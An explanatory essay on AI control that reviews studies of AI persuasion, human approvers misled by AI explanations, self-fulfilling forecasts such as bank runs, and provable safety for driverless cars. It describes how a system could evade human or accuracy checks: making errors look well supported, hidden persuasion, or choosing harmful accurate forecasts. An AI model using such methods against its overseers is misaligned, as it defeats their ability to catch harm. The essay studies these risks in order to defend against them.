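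That extrapolation is rough, and the explanation is less certain than the main result. The researchers limited length and speed together, which also reduced the number of claims, so the test can't show which of the three mattered. An operator who wants the measured reduction would have to impose both limits.

The limit also has two practical problems. First, many people use AI to get a long answer quickly, and a limit strict enough to weaken persuasion would make the product much worse for them. (Caps on a data centre's outbound traffic, such as Anthropic's, are far too loose to weaken persuasion.) Second, the limit made the AI about as persuasive as a champion debater in a single conversation, but a slowed AI system could hold a million conversations at once.

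### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people often change their minds without acting on it. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

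In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking with an AI model made 14,779 British adults more likely to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, asylum seekers and the treatment of pigs. Each conversation lasted about seven minutes and covered one petition. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. In the first of two experiments, the conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. In the second, which used newer models and other methods of persuasion, it raised the rate by 19.7 points.

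The researchers also asked participants for their opinions of the petition before and after the conversation. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not also produce the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. It was 0.18 in the second experiment, which compared eight methods of persuasion. The method that changed opinions most was the least effective at getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points.

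One reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions moved mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Suppose an AI talked to 100 people who agreed with a petition but had not signed it, and 20 of them then signed without anyone's opinion changing. A test that measured only opinions would give this AI a score of zero.

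This is a serious problem for safety tests, because most of them measure opinions. For example, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in conversations about the minimum wage and immigration, with a total of 19,145 participants. They found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Participants rated their agreement with a policy immediately after the conversation and took no action. The ranking may be accurate for opinions, but given the results of the petition study, a developer cannot assume that it also holds for what people do, or that a safeguard which halves a model's effect on opinions will halve its effect on behaviour.

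The throughput test also measured opinions, so the same doubt applies to it. In the petition study, the AI versions that participants felt they had learned most from also changed opinions most (a correlation of 0.87), but perceived learning had no such relationship with signing (−0.15). If the limit on length and speed works by reducing how much information people receive, it may do much less to prevent actions than the drop from 4.1 points to 0.0 suggests. None of these studies repeated the test with donations or petitions.

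The finding of no correlation is uncertain because it rests on few data points, fifteen for the first result and eight for the second. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The eight methods also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes any relationship hard to detect. Opinions and actions may therefore be moderately related. But a company that uses an opinion test to declare a model safe needs evidence of that relationship, and attempts to find it have so far failed.

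Opinion tests can also overstate a model's effect on behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the health part of the study, participants compared two invented food supplements. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, it reversed more people's preferences than information cards did. Yet it made no significant difference to whether participants gave up part of their payment for a trial of the supplement or asked to consult an adviser about it. In the investment part, talking to the model did make people more willing to stake their own bonus. Results from one subject evidently don't carry over to another, and most results from India also differed from those from the other two countries.

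### What a check on the words would remove

Akbulut and colleagues counted eight signs of persuasion, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the conversations about public policy. These signs appeared in 30.3% of the model's messages when the researchers had told it to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. Both versions changed more opinions than the information cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. A monitor that blocked every message with one of these signs would have blocked more than three times as large a share of messages from the first version, but these results don't show that it would have blocked what persuaded people.

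False claims are a more promising target, because they tend to increase along with persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% as accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. With one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the most persuasive instructions, compared with 78% under the others. Training open models further for persuasion raised their persuasive effect by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

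In the *Science* paper, the researchers told one model to make things up, which increased its share of inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore seems to be a by-product of making a great many claims, and not what persuades people, so fact-checking may not be a good defence.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. A perfect fact-checker would remove six or seven of these claims and leave more than 15, nearly three times the total number in the study's average conversation. Readers would be better informed, which is valuable in itself, but they would still be reading a very persuasive text.

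Readers do not do this checking themselves. In the contest with debaters, whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. The models' accuracy also varied widely. Some were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so persuasion does not always require sacrificing accuracy.

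Another possible safeguard is to tell users that the system is trying to influence them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the participants who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, hardly more than chance. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. When the researchers also warned chatbot users in advance and labelled the books "Sponsored", 55.5% chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop.

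A chatbot instructed to hide its promotion was less effective, at 40.7%, but only about 15% of its users reported any bias. When participants were then offered one dollar in exchange for the book they had chosen, most in every group accepted, so the AI had changed which book people picked without making them want it very much.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation on an assigned subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly. After four weeks, they secretly changed the chatbot's instructions for some of the voters. For the next eight weeks, it argued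 against these users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. Another group used an unaltered chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the subject. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the single conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about one.

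Most conversations gave the chatbot no opportunity to raise basic income, and it did so in only about 3.4% of them. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to steer people towards economics, 40% of users never encountered the subject. This only partly explains the small effect, because correcting for the users whom the arguments never reached only doubles the estimate, to 0.068. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to influence people much less than a long discussion does.

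Users of the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could send it the same questions repeatedly and notice when the answers become more political. This is a good argument for inspection where a company or a hacker has altered a chatbot for everyone, but a weaker one where a system tries to influence one particular reader on one occasion, because an auditor who asks the same question may get an ordinary answer.

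The field experiment is the best evidence against the fear that chatbots are quietly changing the politics of whole countries. The researchers made a shift in opinion more likely by choosing a subject on which opinions should be easy to move and paying people to keep using the chatbot, but they also made it less likely by giving the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and not training it to persuade. They measured opinions rather than actions, so the experiment is open to the same objection as the other opinion tests.

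Opportunities for the AI to influence people were scarce in the field experiment because few people ask a chatbot about basic income. They would be routine for an AI agent supervised by an employee who reads, perhaps many times a day, its reports about the very decisions it might try to influence.

Persuasion also fades. In the *Science* study, about two-fifths of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with participants in the contest with debaters, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its participants received another £1, and the AI's effect on what they gave had disappeared.

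If the effect of a conversation fades, it is less likely to cause harm that requires a lasting change of mind, such as a changed vote in an election months away. Fading doesn't help when the person's action takes effect at once. The charity kept the money from the first donation, and an employee who approves a payment and regrets it the next morning may not be able to recover the money.

It is uncertain whether people would yield as readily when more is at stake. Participants had little to lose by giving away part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition, and no ethics committee would allow researchers to persuade them to give up their savings. The closest available evidence on higher-stakes decisions comes from medicine, where professionals have training and a reason to be careful.

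### When the reader is the one who approves

When the monitor in a control scheme is a person, they usually decide with the help of an explanation the AI wrote. Automation bias can then let harm through even if the AI doesn't try to persuade them.

A randomised trial from the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether 44 doctors in Pakistan would follow incorrect advice from an AI. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

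The doctors offered sound AI advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. The flawed advice contained errors in only three cases, so if the other three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the AI. Some in the flawed-advice group therefore presumably never saw the errors, and the effect on those who did may have been even larger.

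The trial was small, used fictitious patients, and had no group without AI advice. It therefore shows that wrong advice does harm compared with right advice, but not that doctors would do better without AI advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they would not. In that study, 46 doctors, nearly all qualified specialists, answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

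That trade-off is excellent for a hospital. The average is less relevant to AI control, because a system trying to cause harm would not make its errors at random. Approvers' performance when a wrong answer comes with a convincing case would matter more. Chanda and colleagues have some figures on this, from decisions in which the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors gave up the correct answer in only 2 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in 15 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it.

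As monitors, these doctors missed 8% of unsupported errors and 65% of errors that seemed well supported. A system that could choose how to present its case would try to make its errors seem well supported. Adding a second approver would help only partly. Even if the two people erred independently, 42% of the errors that seemed well supported would get past both, and people who read the same explanation probably don't err independently.

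These numbers come from very few cases, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to think the source supported it, so the effect of a supportive-looking source could be smaller than the gap between 8% and 65%.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, establishing the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. People would trust an AI system much more after a year of good performance than after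 ten correct suggestions.

Approvers sometimes stop harm, as when a human reviewer refused harmful code in tests that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed. Asking approvers to form their own judgement before they see the AI's is sensible, but it is not enough to make them reliable. The dermatologists did this, and many still abandoned correct answers. Restricting what the AI can tell the approver may help more. An approver who sees the payment, the contract and the supplier's bank details, all from sources the AI cannot edit, has less need for the AI's explanation of why the payment is urgent. But some proposals, likely the complicated ones, are impossible to judge without an explanation.

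Operators can at least test their approvers by planting harmful requests among the genuine ones and counting how many get approved, as airport testers do with dummy weapons. The planted requests need explanations as convincing as the AI system can write. If the explanations are crude, the testers will measure a figure near the 8% and may rely on it when the real figure is closer to 65%.

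## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can lead people to cause harm even if it is accurate and makes no attempt to persuade anyone, because people act on what they expect to happen. Unlike a misleading explanation given to an approver, such a forecast contains nothing false, so a monitor could check every word and figure in it and find nothing wrong.

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the prediction helps make itself true. A traffic forecast can have the opposite effect. If drivers avoid a road because they expect a jam, the road may stay clear.

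Long before machine learning, economists and philosophers argued about whether a public forecast can be accurate when people react to it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate to 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern questioned whether anyone could correctly predict social events in public. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, proved that an accurate public forecast can exist. Suppose the probability of an event changes smoothly with the probability that a forecaster announces. On a graph of one against the other, the curve must cross the diagonal at least once, and at a crossing the announced probability is the true one. The curve may cross more than once, in which case the forecaster can choose which of the accurate probabilities to announce.

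### Risk, stability and optimality

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. Let θ be the model, *D*(θ) the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on its predictions, and ℓ(*z*; θ) the model's loss, a measure of its error on case *z*. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss in the world it has helped to create:

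PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from *D*(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this one produces. In symbols, θ\* is stable if

θ\* minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from *D*(θ\*).

A deployed model is stable if no other model would better fit the world as the deployed model has left it. It is optimal if no other model, once deployed, would fit the resulting world better than the current model fits the present one.

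Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version of their example, the probability of heads is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5). A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. Its expected squared error is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% raises the true probability only to 76.7%, so it is wrong by almost seven points, yet its expected squared error is 0.1833, the lowest possible. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

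A developer who trains a forecaster to reduce its real-world error rewards it for pushing events towards more predictable outcomes. An auditor could catch this particular forecaster by comparing its forecasts with how often the events happened.

### When retraining settles

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. Suppose a firm forecasts sales of a new phone, in thousands, and shops order stock accordingly. Phones on display attract buyers, so that

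outcome = 10 + 0.5 × forecast.

The firm first forecasts sales of 0, then always forecasts the latest sales figure. A forecast of 0 leads to sales of 10, a forecast of 10 to sales of 15, and a forecast of 15 to sales of 17.5. Sales approach 20. A forecast of 20 is the only one that comes true exactly, but it leads to twice the sales that a forecast of 0 would.

Retraining doesn't always settle down like this:

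| How the outcome depends on the forecast | Successive outcomes, starting from a forecast of 0 | Forecast that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5 × forecast | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 20 |
| 40 − forecast | 40, 0, 40, 0 | 20 |
| 10 + 1.5 × forecast | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | −20 |

The second line might describe drivers who avoid whichever road is forecast to be busy. An accurate forecast exists, but retraining overshoots it every time, so the forecasts alternate between too high and too low forever. In the third line, the reaction is so strong that each new forecast is further from the accurate one than the last.

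Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence, which uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution of outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If

ε < γ / β,

repeated retraining converges to a stable model, and there is only one. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is simply that ε is less than 1. The sales example has ε = 0.5, so the distance halves each time. The other two lines of the table have ε = 1 and ε = 1.5 and fail the condition. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is missing.

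A stable model is not necessarily a good one. The stable and optimal models are close when ε is small, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in general they can be far apart.

For AI control, the uniqueness is more useful than the convergence. If people react weakly enough that only one forecast can come true, a check on accuracy leaves the forecaster no choice, because any forecast other than 20 would be visibly wrong.

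### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

Suppose an AI system publishes the probability that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money this month. If the forecast is above one half, it causes enough panic to raise the probability of a run to 0.95. Otherwise, the probability stays at 0.05.

A forecast of 0.95 is then accurate, and so is a forecast of 0.05. The expected squared error of the first is

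0.95 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.0475,

and the second has the same expected error by symmetry. Any other forecast does worse. For example, a forecast of 0.6 causes a run just as often as one of 0.95, but its expected squared error is 0.17.

Suppose one system forecasts a 0.95 chance of a run for each of 1,000 such banks, and another forecasts 0.05 for each of 1,000 similar banks. About 950 banks in the first group suffer a run, compared with about 50 in the second. Both systems have the same average error, and runs happen as often as each forecasts. Checking accuracy therefore can't reveal which outcome a forecaster chose, or that it had a choice. Someone who counted the runs would notice the difference, but to attribute it to the forecasts they would need to know how many runs to expect without them.

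A limit on capacity doesn't help either. A single bit, "run" or "no run", is enough to make the choice.

This can go wrong even if the system has no bad aims. If an alarming forecast caused a run with probability 0.99, its expected squared error would fall to 0.0099, about a fifth of the reassuring forecast's error. Training on accuracy would then favour the forecast that destroys the bank. Heitzig mentions this as a way a system could acquire "a taste for worlds that are easier to predict".

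The example depends on a sudden jump in how customers react, which may seem artificial. Heitzig's own example has a smooth reaction. A founder asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. An answer of 10% discourages everyone enough to make it accurate, while 90% brings in enough money and effort to be accurate too. An answer of 80% would also be accurate, but it is unstable because a slightly different answer would set off a drift towards 10% or 90%.

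Both examples require a strong reaction. A smooth curve can cross the diagonal twice only if the true probability somewhere changes at least as much as the announced one. Many forecasts surely have far less influence than that, because people have other sources of information and a bank's customers may never see the forecast.

### How strongly people react

Some of the best measurements come from search engines. A ranking of search results is in effect a prediction of which result the user will want, and users tend to click whatever is at the top. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this tendency with a browser extension that 85 volunteers used for their ordinary searches over five months. For each search, the extension randomly either left the page unchanged or rearranged it, for example by swapping the first two results. It recorded 56,971 clicks,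 almost all on Google.

Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. Under every order tested, whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings were close to performatively stable. If a search engine put the second-best result first, its operator could cite the clicks as evidence that the prediction was correct, much as the forecaster of bank runs could cite the runs.

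Users' own preferences still affected their clicks. Google's usual first result attracted more clicks in the top position than other results did there, so an investigator could find evidence of which result was better by shuffling the order, but not from clicks under a single fixed order. The researchers had approached the volunteers personally, so they may not have been typical users, though the European Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place move in its competition case against Google.

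The effect is smaller for advertisements. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added about 0.5 clicks per 100 displays, a 21% increase on a low base.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a well-known study of the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. According to the study, the model "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved.

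People decide what to click quickly and with little to lose, and they may be harder to steer when their savings are at stake. But the search experiment shows that several incompatible predictions can each look right in ordinary use, so the bank example is harder to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity.

A trial with a small group may also give the wrong idea of how everyone else will react. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that influence the people in a sample, the wider population or both. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite. They also find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, so a very influential forecaster may have less reliable evidence about its own accuracy.

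### AI forecasters in 2026

Whether AI forecasts have this much influence depends on who trusts them, and they have recently become good enough to deserve some trust. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI program. On ForecastBench, another test, AI models have probably matched top human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

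AI forecasts are also cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking one AI service whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The service gave a probability of 7%, in five minutes and for $8. A second service gave 8.8%. Alexander estimates that a team of human experts would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. He expects businesses to consult AI forecasters before starting new projects, and their investors to do the same. Many founders would then be in the same position as the founder in Heitzig's example.

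Alexander also asked both services about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement had committed money and effort to. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He admits he was shaken, but he didn't give up hope because he thought such an unusual question was probably outside what the services do well. If the movement's donors had believed the forecasts and stopped giving, the treaty would presumably have become less likely, and the forecasts would have looked more accurate.

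His reaction is also evidence against a large effect. He notes that people ignore good advice from AI every day, and he doubts that better forecasts will change public debate much. But a minority of nervous customers who believe a forecast may be enough to cause a bank run.

A good record in forecasting contests is no evidence about which forecast a system would choose when either of two would prove accurate if issued. Most contest questions concern elections, wars and other events that a contest entry can hardly affect, so a good record is good evidence only that the system can find the accurate forecast when there is just one.

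### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes hiding a small random share of an AI system's forecasts from everyone and rewarding the system only for the accuracy of the hidden ones.

A hidden forecast can't influence anyone, so the system gains nothing by trying to steer events. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram in which the reward no longer depends on the world where people act on the forecast.

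The proposal also makes accuracy checks useful again. Suppose the bank's risk of a run is 0.05 when there is no public forecast. A hidden forecast of 0.05 still has an expected squared error of 0.0475. A hidden forecast of 0.95 causes no panic, so it is usually wrong, and its expected squared error is 0.8575, about 18 times as large. Accuracy checks would soon expose a system that habitually chose the alarming forecast, provided it could not tell which forecasts were hidden.

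This protection is weaker against a system that already has harmful aims and is willing to accept a lower score. Such a system could behave well until one particular bank mattered. If the operator hides 1% of forecasts at random, the public has a 99% chance of seeing the forecast that starts the run.

The main drawback is that the forecasts describe a world in which nobody reads them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, investors and consumers react to forecasts of company profits. A company that would have made a profit of 6 without a forecast makes 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the system predicts. If the system publishes a forecast of 6, the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true. A small neural network trained this way learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its errors on published forecasts never went away.

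Heitzig objects that anyone who reads such an answer already knows its premise is false. For example, if a founder wants to know what will happen after her investors see the forecast, the answer doesn't tell her.

This matters much less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that we want predictions of future risks to be self-defeating. For example, a system might forecast a 40% chance that a dam will fail if nobody reads the forecast. If engineers do read it and repair the dam, the forecast overstates the remaining risk, but that error is welcome because the dam is now safer.

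Hiding forecasts also has practical drawbacks. Hiding 1% of them means making 100,000 forecasts to obtain 1,000 scores, and nobody can use the hidden ones. The operator also has to find out what happened in the hidden cases. For example, if the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must try the treatment without having seen the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke add that when a forecast is hidden, nobody may ask a second system the same question, because the first system might then predict what will happen after people read the second one's answer. This would have been easy to arrange when few such systems existed. But Metaculus's summer contest alone had 274 AI programs, and anyone can now buy a forecast for $8, so even if an operator hides its own forecast, the public could still read a similar one.

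### Taking the choice away from the forecaster

To be accurate, a forecaster whose forecasts are published must take its readers' reactions into account. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would let the system do this but would never train it on the effects of its own forecasts. When several forecasts would each come true if published, separate code would choose among them by explicit criteria that outsiders can audit. One possible criterion is the lowest predicted risk of harm, which would select 0.05 in the bank example.

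This seems the right choice for the bank, and it leaves a record of who made it. Bengio and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about the training process, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their proof covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and it excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. A bank run that starts from a single forecast just above one half may not be one of those harms.

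Heitzig would have the system report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, so that the system has nothing left to choose. In the startup example, one version of the rule gives every probability from 10% to 90%. Another gives a smaller set that contains 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, because the startup's chance without any forecast is 40% and readers who start from that figure gradually lower their estimates. Someone still has to choose between the versions, but they can do so before anyone knows which startups or banks the choice will favour.

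A forecast of "10% to 90%" is honest but not very helpful to an investor. Publishing a range of 5% to 95% for a bank might itself frighten customers into withdrawing their money.

Both proposals also rely on estimates of how people would react to forecasts that nobody publishes. If a system wrongly reports that a forecast of 0.05 would fail to reassure the bank's customers, the code that should choose between two accurate forecasts receives only one. The outcome can't reveal the error, because the system publishes 0.95 and the bank run happens as predicted. Heitzig lists estimating these reactions as an open problem.

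An operator could test whether forecasts affect their own outcomes by varying the forecasts at random and comparing the results, as the search experiment did with rankings. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes tests by intervention to detect such effects. Random variation is practical for search results and perhaps for sales forecasts, but no regulator would let a company predict the failure of randomly chosen banks to test how their customers react.

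## Driverless cars, proofs about a modelled road and the record on real ones

Road traffic is easier to measure than bank runs because cars make millions of similar trips and crashes usually leave a record. A monitor that reads only a driverless car's commands cannot tell which are safe, so engineers have looked for guarantees about what happens on the road. Some engineers prove that a car cannot cause a crash in a mathematical model of traffic, and others count real cars' crashes.

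### A formula for the safe gap

The best-known proof comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, accept that no car can be guaranteed never to be in a crash. A car surrounded by others cannot stop them hitting it, and it could avoid being surrounded only by staying in the car park. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

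To obey that rule, a car needs a gap that is large enough for the worst reasonable case. In that case the front car brakes hard, while the rear car takes a moment to respond, speeds up during that moment and then brakes less sharply than the front car. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*c*).

Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *w* the front car's speed and *ρ* the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most *a* while it responds and then brakes by at least *b*, and the front car brakes by at most *c*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

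Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response takes 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *c* are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

The proof extends this to a whole journey by induction:

1. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe.
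2. While the gap stays safe there can be no collision, because the gap would have to become unsafe before it reached zero.
3. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has *ρ* seconds to respond. It must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that it doesn't hit the front car in the meantime.
4. Once the gap is safe again, the argument returns to step 2.

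*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof of this part of RSS. It also describes a way to turn the formal model into code, run that code in a driving simulator and feed any counterexamples back into the model.

### When the front car brakes harder

If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the safe gap grows to 45.4 metres. A rear car that keeps only 40.4 metres and does the minimum the rule requires would then hit the front car at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than they assume, the induction fails and there might be an accident.

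Other assumptions matter even more:

| Assumption changed | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Slippery road halves both cars' braking | 70.5 m |

If an assumption is false, the proof no longer applies, but a crash doesn't necessarily follow. In the first example, the rear car would stop in time if it braked at just over 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, and most cars can brake much harder than that on a dry road.

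A developer could avoid the problem by assuming that the front car can stop instantly, but this would lengthen the gap from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. A lane of five-metre cars travelling at 72 km/h would then carry about 1,000 cars an hour instead of about 1,600. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject such extreme caution because it would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. The regulators would then be deciding how often the proof may fail to apply, and they would need measurements of real braking.

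RSS also assumes that the car has correctly detected what is around it. To deal with detection errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on statistics and on at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each system misses something dangerous in one hour out of 30,000, and the misses are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. If even 1% of the misses have a shared cause, such as fog, both fail about once in 3 million hours. As with two monitors on the same outputs, the second system helps less the more blind spots it shares with the first.

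The blog post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* argues that developers could build a safe car in layers. Neural networks would drive, but a small, formally verified program would block any command that broke the RSS rules. The program would run on a verified kernel like seL4, whose proof assumes that the hardware works.

In a reply to the post, Tom Dietterich argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the car would have to accurately estimate its uncertainty about things it has never encountered, such as a new kind of personal transport. He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The post's author agreed and changed the title.

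Another commenter objected that RSS deals with pedestrians mostly by assuming that they follow the rules too. A proof about fault gives little assurance that a pedestrian who steps out at the wrong moment won't be harmed, and an AI control scheme would need to prevent harm whoever was to blame.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying the same method to AI systems in general. Their approach has three components:

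- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. In RSS, this consists of the equations of motion and the limits on braking.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, such as never hitting the car in front.
- A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate effects where it cannot be exact. A proof using such a model would cover physical channels that an output monitor misses, but only if the model includes those channels.

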